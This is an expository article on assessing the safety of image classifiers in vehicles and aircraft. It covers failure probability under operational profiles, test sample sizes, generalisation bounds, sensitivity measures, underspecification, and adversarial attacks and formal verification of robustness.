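# Measuring how well a trained classifier's responses generalise, as evidence for safety

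## What a general response is and why safety depends on it

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a camera image "pedestrian", "cyclist" or "vehicle". Engineers train most modern classifiers by supplying thousands or millions of labelled examples, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. In use, almost every input differs from all of those examples, for instance because the light has changed, the camera is older or the pedestrian is carrying an umbrella. A classifier's responses are general to the extent that they stay correct on inputs outside the training examples. Safety depends on this property when a car brakes or an aircraft system warns its pilot based on a classifier's output, because nobody can collect every scene in advance.

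### Training, testing and the finished function

The training procedure described above is called supervised learning. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, describes its steps in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning. A cost function measures the difference between the model's output and the label, and the learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to improve accuracy. In a deep neural network, a model built from many layers of simple arithmetic, these parameters are called weights.

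Good performance on the training examples is weak evidence that a model generalises, since the model can fit accidental details of those examples. Developers therefore hold back a test set, which the training algorithm never receives. In *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) treat producing evidence that a model performs well on unseen inputs as the central task of verifying it. In their account, the test data share features with the training data but may also include cases chosen to probe a requirement. If the error on the test data is too high, the team collects more data or trains the model again.

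Once training stops, the classifier is a fixed function from inputs to labels. EASA's paper covers only models that stay frozen after approval, not those that keep learning in service. For each image, the network computes a score between 0 and 1 for every class, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest score. The same image always gets the same scores and the same label, so the calculation involves no chance, even though people often read the scores as probabilities. The function that matters is the one in the finished product. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that developers train on powerful computers while the aircraft carries a much smaller one, and that moving the model from one to the other can introduce subtle discrepancies.

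### Why a fixed function has a failure probability

A classifier that always gives the same image the same label is either right or wrong about that image, but it can still have a 2% chance of failure because which image comes next is uncertain. Software engineers argued about whether probability applies to software failure long before neural networks. A practitioner interviewed in *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (2019) recalled that many experts believed software fails deterministically, and that contractors denied that their software failed at all. In 2015, a critic on a mailing list for safety engineers was still telling Bev Littlewood, who had published on software reliability since 1973, that applying probability to software failure had been wrong for over 30 years. The critic had also written that the environment is random and the software is not. In *Software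 reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, Littlewood (2015) replied that the randomness of the environment was exactly the point.

To turn this into a number, engineers need an operational profile: the probability with which each input occurs in actual use. Write f(x) for the label that the classifier gives to input x, g(x) for the correct label (the ground truth), and p(x) for the probability of x under the operational profile. Let e(x), the error indicator, equal 1 where f(x) and g(x) differ and 0 where they agree. Then

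failure probability per input = Σ e(x) · p(x), summed over every x in the input space.

In words, it is the total probability of all the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Equivalently, it is the fraction of inputs on which the classifier fails over an endless sequence drawn independently from the profile. The definition comes from Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, who use the machine-learning term "generalisation error" and show that it is the same quantity as the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, call it the probability of misclassification per input.

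Nobody can compute the sum directly, because even a colour image 32 pixels square, with 256 levels in each of three colour channels, can take about 10^7398 values. Both the correct labels and the profile are unknown for nearly all of them. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual substitute, the share of errors on a finite test set. An assessor is therefore uncertain about both which inputs will arrive and which inputs trigger failures, and *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) keeps these two uncertainties separate. The failure probability already accounts for the first. The second is a gap in the assessor's knowledge, which is why they might be only 90% confident that the failure probability is below one in ten thousand.

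A single failure, however striking, does little to close that gap. As *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) observes of programs in general, a counterexample proves that failing inputs exist and carries no information about how often they occur. (The same paper deals neatly with programs that do use random numbers, by counting the random seed as part of the input.)

The sum also counts every error equally, but safety engineers have to consider how severe the consequences are. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an unfamiliar road sign that requires drivers to stop. No hazard follows if the classifier mistakes it for a different sign that also means stop, but the car may drive through if the classifier mistakes it for anything else. Rare errors with severe consequences can matter as much as frequent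 mild ones, so an assessor will often want the same sum over dangerous errors only.

### One classifier, two error rates

A failure probability depends on the profile as well as the classifier, because the profile is part of the definition. For example, a classifier that errs on 1% of daytime images and 8% of night-time images has a measured error of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.7% on a test set that is 90% daytime. In a vehicle that spends half its time driving at night, the same classifier has a failure probability of 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 8% = 4.5%, more than two and a half times the test figure. The test result was an average weighted by whatever mixture of images the collectors happened to gather, so the two figures differ even though the test contained no mistake in the ordinary sense.

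The mixture of day and night inputs can reverse a comparison between two versions of a classifier. Suppose the developers retrain the classifier and the new version has an error rate of 0.5% by day and 10% by night. On the same test set, its overall error rate is 1.45%, which looks like an improvement over the old version's 1.7%. But in the vehicle where half the inputs are at night, the new version fails on 5.25% of inputs, compared with 4.5% for the old one.

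Reporting the error rates for day (1%) and night (8%) separately solves much of this problem, because readers can then calculate the error rate for any share of night driving. It is 1% plus seven percentage points times that share, so a 2% limit is met only if night driving makes up less than about a seventh of use. But this calculation assumes that the 8% rate applies to the night conditions in which the vehicle will be used. If the test images came from well-lit city streets and the vehicle is used on country roads, reweighting day and night will not give the true error rate.

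### The operating domain and how inputs drift from it

A system's operational design domain is the set of stated conditions under which it should work. The definition common in the car industry, from the standard SAE J3016, covers environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. An operational profile describes how often each condition occurs, so a vehicle that drives half its time at night and one that rarely does may have the same domain but different profiles. Nobody can write a domain down completely. Abrecht and colleagues note that a description of an intersection can list lanes, signs, weather and illumination, but that the combinations at the pixel level are practically infinite. EASA asks aviation developers to describe the domain for the whole system and, in more detail, for the learned component. *Formulating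 a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) reports that EASA gives no further guidance on how to write either description, and proposes a tabular language for writing them.

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used for training or testing and those that arrive in use. The day and night example shows its mildest form, where familiar conditions occur in new proportions. Shift can also come from the equipment, as when an ageing camera produces different pixels from the same street, or from changes in the world. For example, electric scooters appeared on roads after many data sets were complete. Abrecht and colleagues expect a detector trained on such data to label scooter riders as pedestrians, who move differently. No test set drawn from the old data, however large, can reveal that error.

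### Correctness, invariance and sensitivity

Engineers can't label every input, so they often test an easier property, invariance, which means that the output stays the same when they alter an image in a way that should not matter. Invariance is distinct from correctness on unseen inputs, and both are distinct from sensitivity, which means that the output changes when the input changes in a way that should matter. Rain on a speed-limit sign should not change the label, but repainting the 3 in "30" as an 8 should, even though it may alter fewer pixels.

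A classifier that outputs "pedestrian" for every image is perfectly invariant, since no fog, blur or tampering will change its answer, but it is useless. Invariance is therefore evidence of safety only once someone has shown that the original answer was correct and that altering the image did not change the correct answer.

The second condition is harder to meet than it looks. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, examined a classifier of handwritten digits that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct label on 87% of the test images if each pixel changed by at most 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then made alterations within that limit that led human labellers to see a different digit. The classifier and the humans agreed on only 60% of the images altered by an automated method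 and 12% of those altered by hand, the latter no better than chance among ten digits.

The guarantee held throughout, but the assumption that a small change in pixels never changes the digit was false. The researchers also proved that there is no simple fix, because a measure of distance that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. They made the altered digits deliberately, using a very simple data set, so the percentages don't indicate failure rates on the road. The results do show that training for more invariance can reduce sensitivity, and in these experiments the more robust models disagreed with people more often.

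Researchers can avoid the trap by reporting the two properties separately. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this for models that score how well a caption fits an image. It measures how much the score changes when a paraphrase replaces the caption, and how often the true caption scores higher than one with a changed object, colour or count. A model that gave every caption the same score would do perfectly on the first measure and get zero on the second.

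### Why ordinary software assurance falls short

Before a safety-critical system enters service, its developers usually have to present a safety case, a reasoned and defensible argument that the system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. For conventional software, much of the evidence comes from how people wrote the program. They start from a written specification, trace each piece of code back to a requirement, review the code line by line, and run tests until every branch (every path the program can take at a decision point) has executed at least once. Each of these practices provides weaker evidence, or none, when the program is a trained network.

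*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) found that the car industry's main functional-safety standard assumes complete specifications, whereas a training set is a necessarily incomplete list of examples. The paper suggests that categories such as "pedestrian" may resist complete definition by rules, which is also why engineers use machine learning for them. Partial rules are still possible. For example, a requirement that pedestrians be under nine feet tall would at least screen out some false detections.

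Code review does no better, because the behaviour depends on millions of weights that no reviewer can interpret, and retraining on slightly different data may change them completely. Branch coverage doesn't help either, because every input goes through essentially the same arithmetic. As Bezzecchi and colleagues note, one test case can achieve 100% coverage, so the measure can't show whether the testing was adequate.

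Salay and colleagues judged that about 40% of the standard's 34 techniques for individual software units could not apply to a learned component at all. The rest, including fault injection and tests at boundary values, applied directly or after adaptation. The ordinary code around the network still needs to be assured in the usual way. But conventional methods do not establish whether the learned function gives correct outputs on inputs that nobody has tried.

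Aviation regulators have responded with what EASA calls learning assurance, which shifts attention to the data, the training process and evidence of generalisation. They are moving cautiously. EASA's 2024 paper excludes learned components from the two most critical levels of aircraft software. The draft standard *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), from the industry standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, has the same exclusion and covers only supervised models that stop learning before deployment. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that EASA had yet to respond to public comments on its first proposed AI regulations, published in November 2025.

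### The kinds of evidence

A learned component has no complete specification to check it against, so the case for its safety depends largely on measurement. The available methods measure different things, and a component can do well on one but poorly on another.

| Kind of evidence | Question it addresses |
|---|---|
| Learning theory and test statistics | How far above the measured error could the true error be? |
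| Proof and deliberate attack | Can any small change to this input produce a wrong label? |
| Random sampling around an input | What share of altered versions keep the correct label? |
| Controlled tests on altered or newly collected images | How much accuracy is lost when conditions change? |
| Test search and coverage measures | Where do failures lie, and which conditions has nobody tested? |
| Reliability models | What failure probability follows for a given operational profile? |
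| Field data and runtime monitors | How often do failures occur in service, and can a separate check catch them? |

The limit on the failure probability comes from the safety target for the whole vehicle or aircraft, not from any of these methods, and it depends on what the other components can do when the classifier is wrong.

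## What theory and test statistics can establish

A classifier's error rate on a held-out test set is the most direct estimate of how often it will fail. If it gets 2% of the test images wrong, its failure probability per input is probably close to 2%, but another sample of images would have given a slightly different figure. How much the measured rate can differ from the true one depends on the number of images and how the testers chose them.

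### How many images a claim needs

Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, puts a number on this. If testers draw n inputs independently from the operational profile, then for any margin ε

Pr(|true error − measured error| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

The true error is the probability that the classifier gets an input wrong, and the measured error is the share of the n inputs that it gets wrong. The right-hand side of the inequality doesn't depend on the classifier, so the inequality holds equally for a ten-line program and a network with a billion weights.

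The required sample size n comes from setting the right-hand side equal to the risk of being misled that the testers will accept. At 5%, which corresponds to 95% confidence, n = ln(40)/(2ε²), or about 1.84/ε². A margin of one percentage point requires about 18,400 images. Because the margin is squared, 0.1 points requires 1.84 million images and 0.01 points requires 184 million.

These numbers are larger than they need to be for a good classifier. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the chance variation at an error rate near 50%, where it is greatest, but the number of errors varies much less when errors are rare. An exact calculation takes this into account. Its upper limit is the largest failure probability p for which the chance of seeing k or fewer errors in n trials is at least 5%. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) points out that no tighter limit is possible,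 because the calculation gives the exact worst-case error rate.

### A test with no failures

The exact calculation is simple when the classifier makes no errors. A classifier with failure probability p gets n independent inputs right with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for n gives almost exactly 3/p. To be 95% confident that the failure probability is below 0.0002, testers therefore need about 15,000 trials without a failure (a later section derives a sample size this way for an aircraft's sign detector). From the same trials, Hoeffding's inequality would guarantee only that the failure probability is below about 1.1%, a bound 55 times looser.

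The 95% means that a classifier with a failure probability of 0.0002 or higher would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that a classifier which passed meets the limit, because that also depends on how plausible it was before the test that the classifier met it.

The test also rejects many classifiers that meet the limit. A classifier with a failure probability of 0.0001, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 15,000 trials without an error. Even one with a tenth of the permitted failure probability fails the test about a quarter of the time. Testers can allow one error, but they have to decide this before they start, and they then need about 23,700 trials to support the same claim. If they instead extend the test whenever an error occurs, the chance of passing a classifier that exceeds the limit rises above 5%.

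### What counts as an independent trial

All of these formulas assume that each test input is an independent draw from the operational profile. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, describe the corresponding assumption in machine learning, that training and test data come from the same distribution, and add that the data must correspond to the intended operational domain. If they don't, the arithmetic is still right but it describes a different mixture of inputs, as in the earlier example of day and night driving. (A later section covers reweighting.)

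Dependence between test images is a harder problem to notice. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 15,000 frames in just over eight minutes. Consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so a classifier that gets one right will almost certainly get the next one right, and the second frame adds very little evidence.

Survey statisticians have a standard formula for this. If the n images come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between the errors within a group, then the measured error is only as precise as it would be with

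effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent images. Take 150 video clips of 100 frames each. If ρ is 0.5, the 15,000 frames are worth about 300 independent ones, and a test without failures supports a limit of roughly 1%, not 0.02%. If the frames in each clip are perfect duplicates (ρ = 1), the effective sample size is 150, the number of clips. What matters is the number of different drives, places and days, and storing more frames from each of them hardly helps.

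Public test sets can have the same problem. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) use a test set with an ordered sequence of slightly altered versions of each original image. They treat their results on it as summaries, not as estimates from independent frames, and leave error margins based on whole sequences to future work.

Independence also fails when developers use the test set to choose the classifier. If they try many versions and keep the one with the best score, part of that score is luck. Hoeffding's inequality still holds if they multiply its right-hand side by the number of versions they tried. For 1,000 versions, a margin of one percentage point takes about 53,000 images instead of 18,400. The increase is fairly modest because the required number of images grows only with the logarithm of the number of versions.

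### Bounds computed from the training data

Training is also a choice among candidates, made using the training images. In principle, the same correction could therefore turn the error on those images into a guarantee about new ones, without a test set. But a network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, which is so many candidates that, with 50,000 training images, the margin is about 1,490 percentage points. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so the guarantee is true but uninformative, which theorists call "vacuous".

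A statement of this type is a generalisation bound. With a chosen level of confidence, it guarantees that

true error ≤ training error + complexity term,

where the complexity term shrinks as the training set grows and increases with the range of functions that the training procedure could have produced. Classical theory measured that range for the whole family of networks, and there is a simple reason why this could not work for large ones. Large networks can fit images with randomly assigned labels, reaching zero training error while being wrong about 90% of the time on new images in a ten-class problem. A bound that depends only on the architecture and the training error has to cover that network too, so it can't go below 90% for any network of the same design that fits its training data perfectly.

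Researchers have since looked for complexity terms that depend on the network that training produced. Some use the sizes of its weights. With one such term, Bazinet and colleagues calculated a bound of about 4 × 10^21 percent for a standard image network trained on CIFAR-10, a public set of small colour images in ten classes.

PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") include a complexity term that depends on how far apart two probability distributions over the weights are. Researchers choose one distribution before training and the other after it. For a network with 4.2 million weights that reads handwritten digits, *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) gives a classical bound of 946.8%, against a measured test error of 0.82%. In addition, the usual PAC-Bayes guarantee applies to a network that draws its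 weights at random for each prediction, not to the fixed network that a manufacturer would install.

Compression is another route, because a network that can be described in few bits belongs to a small set of candidates. By the arithmetic above, a margin of ten percentage points with 50,000 images allows about 1,400 bits, or 180 bytes, for the entire network. Bazinet and colleagues got down to about 30 bytes on CIFAR-10, but only by first training a network on half of the training set and compressing what the remaining images added.

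### How tight the bounds are now

The best recent bounds are much tighter than this, mostly because they rely less on complexity. To bound a network's error, Bazinet and colleagues train a second, simpler network whose error is easier to bound, and count how often the two disagree on unlabelled images. Whenever the first network is wrong, either the second is also wrong or the two disagree, so adding upper limits on the second network's error rate and the disagreement rate gives an upper limit on the first network's error rate. Of the methods they tried for the simpler network, training it on a random subset of the data and testing it on the rest gave the tightest bound.

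Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, split the training data into five parts and train a network on each combination of four. They then classify each image in the remaining part by a vote among its nearest neighbours, comparing images by the values in the network's last hidden layer. The bound adds up limits on three measured quantities:

- how often the vote is wrong,
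- how often it disagrees with the network trained on the same four parts,
- how often that network disagrees with the final one, trained on everything.

For their best CIFAR-10 network the three quantities were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%, and allowances for sampling error brought the total to 12.4%.

The table also includes two earlier results that Göring and colleagues list for comparison, one by Dziugaite and Roy and one by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. Both earlier results apply to networks with randomised weights. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes.

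| Images | Bound | Measured test error | Guaranteed upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Dziugaite and Roy, 2017 | about 2.5% | about 17% |
| MNIST | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2021 | about 1.4% | about 2.3% |
| MNIST | *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* | 0.82% | 8.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | Bazinet and colleagues | 5.84% | 17.36% |
| CIFAR-10 | Göring and colleagues | 4.3% | 12.4% |
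| CIFAR-100 | Göring and colleagues | 19.4% | 44.6% |

This is progress for theorists, since a decade ago nearly every entry in the last column would have been over 100%. But an ordinary test set still gives a safety engineer a much tighter limit. If a network gets 4.3% of 10,000 independent test images wrong, its true error is below about 4.7%, with 95% confidence. A limit of 12.4% is also more than 600 times the 0.02% in the zero-failure example.

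The newer bounds are most useful when labelled images are scarce, because they replace some of the labels with unlabelled images. They come closest to the measured error when researchers apply the nearest-neighbour vote to an unmodified network that others trained on different data. In that setting, Göring and colleagues certify an error below 1.4% on CIFAR-10, where the measured error is 0.9%. But that calculation needs labelled images that the vote does not use, so it is a form of held-out test.

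Kaindl and Kramer proposed in 2020 that engineers use generalisation bounds in the hazard analysis of a whole system. The team trains the classifier, estimates its error by experiment and computes a bound. If the bound is too high, the team adds data and repeats the process. Kaindl and Kramer acknowledged that the bounds of the time were off by orders of magnitude. They also noted that the most useful data to add are rare and difficult cases, but that adding them on purpose changes the distribution of the training data, which the bound assumes matches the distribution in use. Göring and colleagues warn against over-trusting their guarantee, which covers classification error under the stated assumptions and does not certify robustness or the safety of a deployment.

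Complexity measures may also fail to track generalisation even in relative terms. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained the same network on the same pictures of clothing and changed only the training algorithm or its step size. The test error barely changed. The path norm, a widely used measure that combines the sizes of the weights along every route from input to output, fell from around 100,000 to around 0.1 when they changed the algorithm, and rose again when they reduced the step size. A well-regarded PAC-Bayes measure was steadier, but it gave almost the same values for three data sets of very different difficulty.

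Zhang and Louis also examined a bound based on compression, which was among the tightest available. Its complexity term stayed flat as the training set grew. Most of the bound came from the compressed network's errors on the training data, so it may have measured the quality of the compression more than anything about the original network. They object to measures that change by orders of magnitude when the error and the predictions stay nearly the same, though they concede that some researchers think a measure should respond to the choice of training algorithm, since that choice can change the learned function.

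### Predicting generalisation from the network's response

Weights are hard to interpret, so other researchers have studied how the output changes when the input changes. Intuitively, a network that has learned something general should not change its output sharply in response to a tiny change in an image.

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, measured this with the input-output Jacobian. For an image x, the Jacobian J(x) is a table of derivatives, in which the entry J_ij gives the rate at which the score for class i changes as pixel j changes. The scores here are the ones between 0 and 1. The norm of the Jacobian condenses the table into one number,

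‖J(x)‖ = √(Σ J_ij²), summed over all classes i and pixels j.

If someone adds a little random noise of variance v to every pixel, the squared change in the scores is on average about v‖J(x)‖². The researchers averaged ‖J(x)‖ over the test images, a calculation that needs no labels.

They trained thousands of networks on four image data sets, varying the depth, width, training algorithm and other settings. In the main comparisons they kept only networks that classified every training image correctly (at least 99.9% of them for CIFAR-100), so that differences in fit to the training data would not affect the results. On all four data sets, networks with a smaller average norm tended to have a smaller generalisation gap, the difference between training and test accuracy. They also compared pairs of networks that differed in only one respect. Training on true instead of random labels, or on extra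 shifted copies of the images, reduced both the gap and the norm.

The relationship does not hold for single images. The images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than correctly classified ones. This happens because small changes in the pixels hardly move the scores when a network gives nearly all of its score to one class, whether that class is right or wrong. Confident mistakes therefore look very stable, so the norm is a poor way to detect the errors that safety engineers worry about most.

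Novak and colleagues' correlation holds among networks that had already fitted their training data. This restriction matters because the classifier that labels everything "pedestrian" has a Jacobian norm of zero everywhere, which is the best possible value. They also tested only fully connected networks, an older and simpler design than those in most cameras.

### Perturbation response curves

A derivative describes only infinitesimal changes. Schiff, Quanz and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves*, studied larger changes by altering training images by increasing amounts and plotting the network's accuracy at each amount. Their main perturbation blends an image, pixel by pixel, with a second image that contributes up to half of the mixture. The second image can come from the same class or a different one, and the method can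 also blend the network's internal values instead of the pixels.

The Gi-score and the Pal-score each reduce a response curve to a single number, and both are adapted from measures of income inequality. The Gi-score, named after the Gini coefficient, is based on a plot of the accumulated area under the response curve against the size of the perturbation. An ideal network, with 100% accuracy at every perturbation size, gives a straight diagonal line. The Gi-score is the area between that line and the actual network's line, divided by the area under the diagonal, so an ideal network scores 0. The Pal-score, named after the Palma ratio, uses the same plot. It divides the area under the actual network's line for the largest 60% of perturbations by the area for the smallest 10%.

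Suppose one network's accuracy falls steadily from 100% to 50% as the perturbation grows, while another's drops to 50% almost at once and stays there. A test at the largest perturbation can't distinguish them, but the Gi-score, which uses the whole curve, is 0.17 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

Schiff and colleagues tested the scores on 550 networks from a 2020 competition on predicting generalisation, covering eight combinations of data set and architecture. The competition's metric is based on how much information a measure gives about the generalisation gap beyond what the training settings already reveal, and higher is better. The best single version of the Gi-score, which blends the pixels of images from the same class, averaged 21.41. The winning entry, which combined two measures, scored 21.43, and accuracy at the half-and-half blend scored 17.48 on its own. Combining the Gi-score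 with that accuracy gave 23.62.

The averages hide large differences between groups of networks. On one group trained on CIFAR-10, the best version overall scored only 0.84, while a version that blended internal values across classes scored 7.88. On fully convolutional networks, which process the image with small sliding filters throughout, plain accuracy at the half-and-half blend did better than either of the new scores. Someone with a new architecture would not know which version to trust without first measuring the generalisation gap, which the score is meant to predict, on many similar networks. The researchers also say their method has no theoretical basis yet.

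Another network can learn the measure. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Complexity Measures*, trained one to predict the gap between training and true loss. On a toy problem of fitting sine curves from ten points, its predictions closely matched the actual gaps (R² = 0.96). Such a predictor learns from earlier tasks, so its accuracy on a new task depends on how closely that task resembles them.

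### The same measures under distribution shift

In these studies the test images came from the same source as the training images. Safety engineers need to know what happens when the sources differ, and the evidence for that case is weaker. Huang, Yu and Zhang (2024), in *A practical generalization metric for deep networks benchmarking*, included noisy images and unfamiliar classes in their tests, and found that most theoretical estimates of generalisation did not correlate with their practical measurements.

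Nakai and colleagues ran a more systematic test in 2026. They trained many versions of three image networks on CIFAR-10, computed a wide range of measures from the original data alone, and checked whether each measure correctly ranked the networks by the drop from training accuracy to accuracy on corrupted or perturbed images. Measures that ranked the networks well on clean images did not reliably do so on corrupted or perturbed ones. Many measures ranked fairly well when the networks differed in how strongly training penalised large weights, but many did no better than chance when the networks differed in the step size of training.

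The researchers then used each measure to pick one network from each of 26 groups, and scored each pick from 0 (the smallest drop in accuracy in the group) to 1 (the largest). A measure based on input gradients, a close relative of the Jacobian norm, averaged 0.135, while random picks averaged 0.394. So a network's response to small input changes carries some information about its behaviour under corruption. However, picking the network with the best accuracy on clean validation images scored 0.178, and the two methods' margins of error overlap widely. A small drop also doesn't imply high accuracy, since a network's drop may be small because its accuracy was low to begin with.

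These measures can help developers choose between candidate networks. None of them gives a failure probability, and a ranking can't replace one in a safety case.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different classifiers with equally good scores on held-out data. Even a perfect measurement on the test distribution would give developers no reason to prefer one of these classifiers to another, so which one they get depends on arbitrary details of training.

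The random seed is a number that determines a network's initial weights and the order in which it receives the training images. D'Amour and colleagues trained networks with the same data and settings, but varied choices, such as the seed, that left the held-out score unchanged. They then ran stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs designed to probe a specific behaviour. Equally accurate networks behaved differently in every field they examined, including computer vision, medical imaging and predictions from health records.

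Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of misleading training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Any classifier trained for accuracy on those images would learn to use the ink, so retraining with another seed would reproduce the fault. When a procedure is underspecified, whether the classifier handles a new condition well may depend on the seed. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) attributes this variation to the training objective, which measures error only on data from the original distribution and so leaves performance on other data undetermined.

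A classifier can pass a sound statistical test and still have a weakness that matters when conditions change. Two classifiers might both get 15,000 independent test images right, even though one of them always fails in a condition that occurs in one input in 10,000. A test of that size has a 22% chance of containing no such input. The claim that this classifier's failure probability is below 0.0002 is still correct, since the true value is 0.0001. But if the vehicle moves to a region where the condition occurs in one input in a hundred, the failure probability rises to 1%. The other classifier may have no such weakness, but the test results are the same for both.

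Test results therefore apply only to the particular set of weights tested, not to every network trained the same way. If a supplier retrains the network, even on the same data, the new version may match the old one's score on the test set and still behave differently on other data. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for each behaviour that the application requires. They describe three ways to do so: comparing accuracy across subgroups of the test data, measuring accuracy on data that differ from the training data in a known way, and changing individual inputs to see whether the output changes as it should.

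## Checking the neighbourhood of an input by proof, attack and random sampling

Testers who change individual inputs, as D'Amour and colleagues recommend, can try only a few altered copies of each photograph. A classifier that classifies those correctly may still misclassify another, nearly identical copy. Testers can search for such an error with an attack, try to prove that none exists, or estimate how common such errors are by random sampling.

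### The region around an input

"Near" needs a definition, and the usual one is a norm ball: the set of all inputs within a distance ε of the original input x. Researchers most often measure distance by the largest change to any single pixel value, which mathematicians write as L∞. The ball then contains every image x′ with

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

Researchers usually state the radius in brightness levels out of 255. At ε = 8/255, every red, green and blue value in the image can rise or fall by up to 8 levels, or about 3% of the full range, a change that is hard to see.

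A classifier is locally robust at x if it gives the correct label to every input in the ball around x. The images in the ball are too numerous to check one at a time. A colour image 32 pixels square has 3,072 values, and with 17 possible levels for each, the ball contains up to 10^3780 images. The definition assumes that every input in the ball has the same correct label. Tramèr and colleagues used altered digits to show that this can be false when the ball is large.

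A toy classifier with two inputs shows how the methods work. It calculates two hidden values from the inputs x1 and x2, and then a score:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2), score = h1 + h2 − 1.7.

ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The classifier outputs "stop sign" if the score is positive and "other sign" otherwise. The score at the input (1, 0) is 0.3. Suppose that "stop sign" is the correct label for this input. The ball of radius 0.1 around it is the square in which x1 lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x2 lies between −0.1 and 0.1.

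### Searching for a wrong answer

An adversarial attack looks for an input in the ball that the classifier gets wrong. The standard method is projected gradient descent. At each step, it uses the network's derivatives to calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the error, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, and pulls back any pixel that has left the ball.

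In the toy classifier, lowering x1 by a small amount lowers the score by twice as much, while changing x2 has no effect because it changes h1 and h2 by equal and opposite amounts. The attack therefore lowers x1 to 0.9, the edge of the square, where the score is 0.1. The attack fails because the score is still positive. If the constant in the formula were 1.9 instead of 1.7, the score would be 0.1 at the centre and −0.1 at the edge, and the attack would have found an adversarial example.

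A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, because a different attack may succeed. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 network to cope with the worst cases of random noise. It classified 89.91% of the unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy was 41.79% under projected gradient descent with ten steps, 33.45% with twenty steps, and zero under another well-known attack. A tester who ran only the ten-step attack would have concluded that the network was robust on about two-fifths of the images.

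Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, describe accuracy under attack as an upper limit on the share of images where the classifier is locally robust. A lower limit has to come from proof. They add that the upper limit depends on the choice of attack, so ranking classifiers by accuracy under attack may not give their true order.

### Proving that no wrong answer exists

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that every input in the ball gets the correct label. Most verifiers use bound propagation, which starts from the range of each input feature and works out the range of each value in the network, layer by layer.

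The simplest version uses plain intervals. In the toy classifier, x1 − x2 is at least 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and at most 1.1 + 0.1 = 1.2, and the same limits hold for x1 + x2. Both are always positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The sum of h1 and h2 therefore lies between 1.6 and 2.4, and the score lies between −0.1 and 0.7. Because this range includes negative scores, it does not prove that the score stays positive.

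But the score can't really fall to −0.1. That would require h1 and h2 to equal 0.8 at the same time, and h1 is 0.8 only when x2 = 0.1, while h2 is 0.8 only when x2 = −0.1. Plain intervals ignore the fact that both hidden values depend on the same x2. A better verifier keeps track of the linear terms:

score = (x1 − x2) + (x1 + x2) − 1.7 = 2·x1 − 1.7 ≥ 2 × 0.9 − 1.7 = 0.1.

The x2 terms cancel, and the score is at least 0.1 throughout the square. Because the score is always positive, this one line of arithmetic proves the label for infinitely many inputs. The lower bound cannot be any higher, because the attack found an input where the score is exactly 0.1.

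Real networks are harder to verify because the number entering a ReLU may be negative for some images in the ball and positive for others. No single linear formula then describes the output, so the verifier encloses it between two straight lines. If the number z ranges from −1 to 1, for example, ReLU(z) lies between a·z and (z + 1)/2 for any slope a from 0 to 1. The verifier carries these lines through the remaining layers to obtain a lower limit on the gap between the correct class's score and each other score. It can adjust the slopes to make that limit as high as possible.

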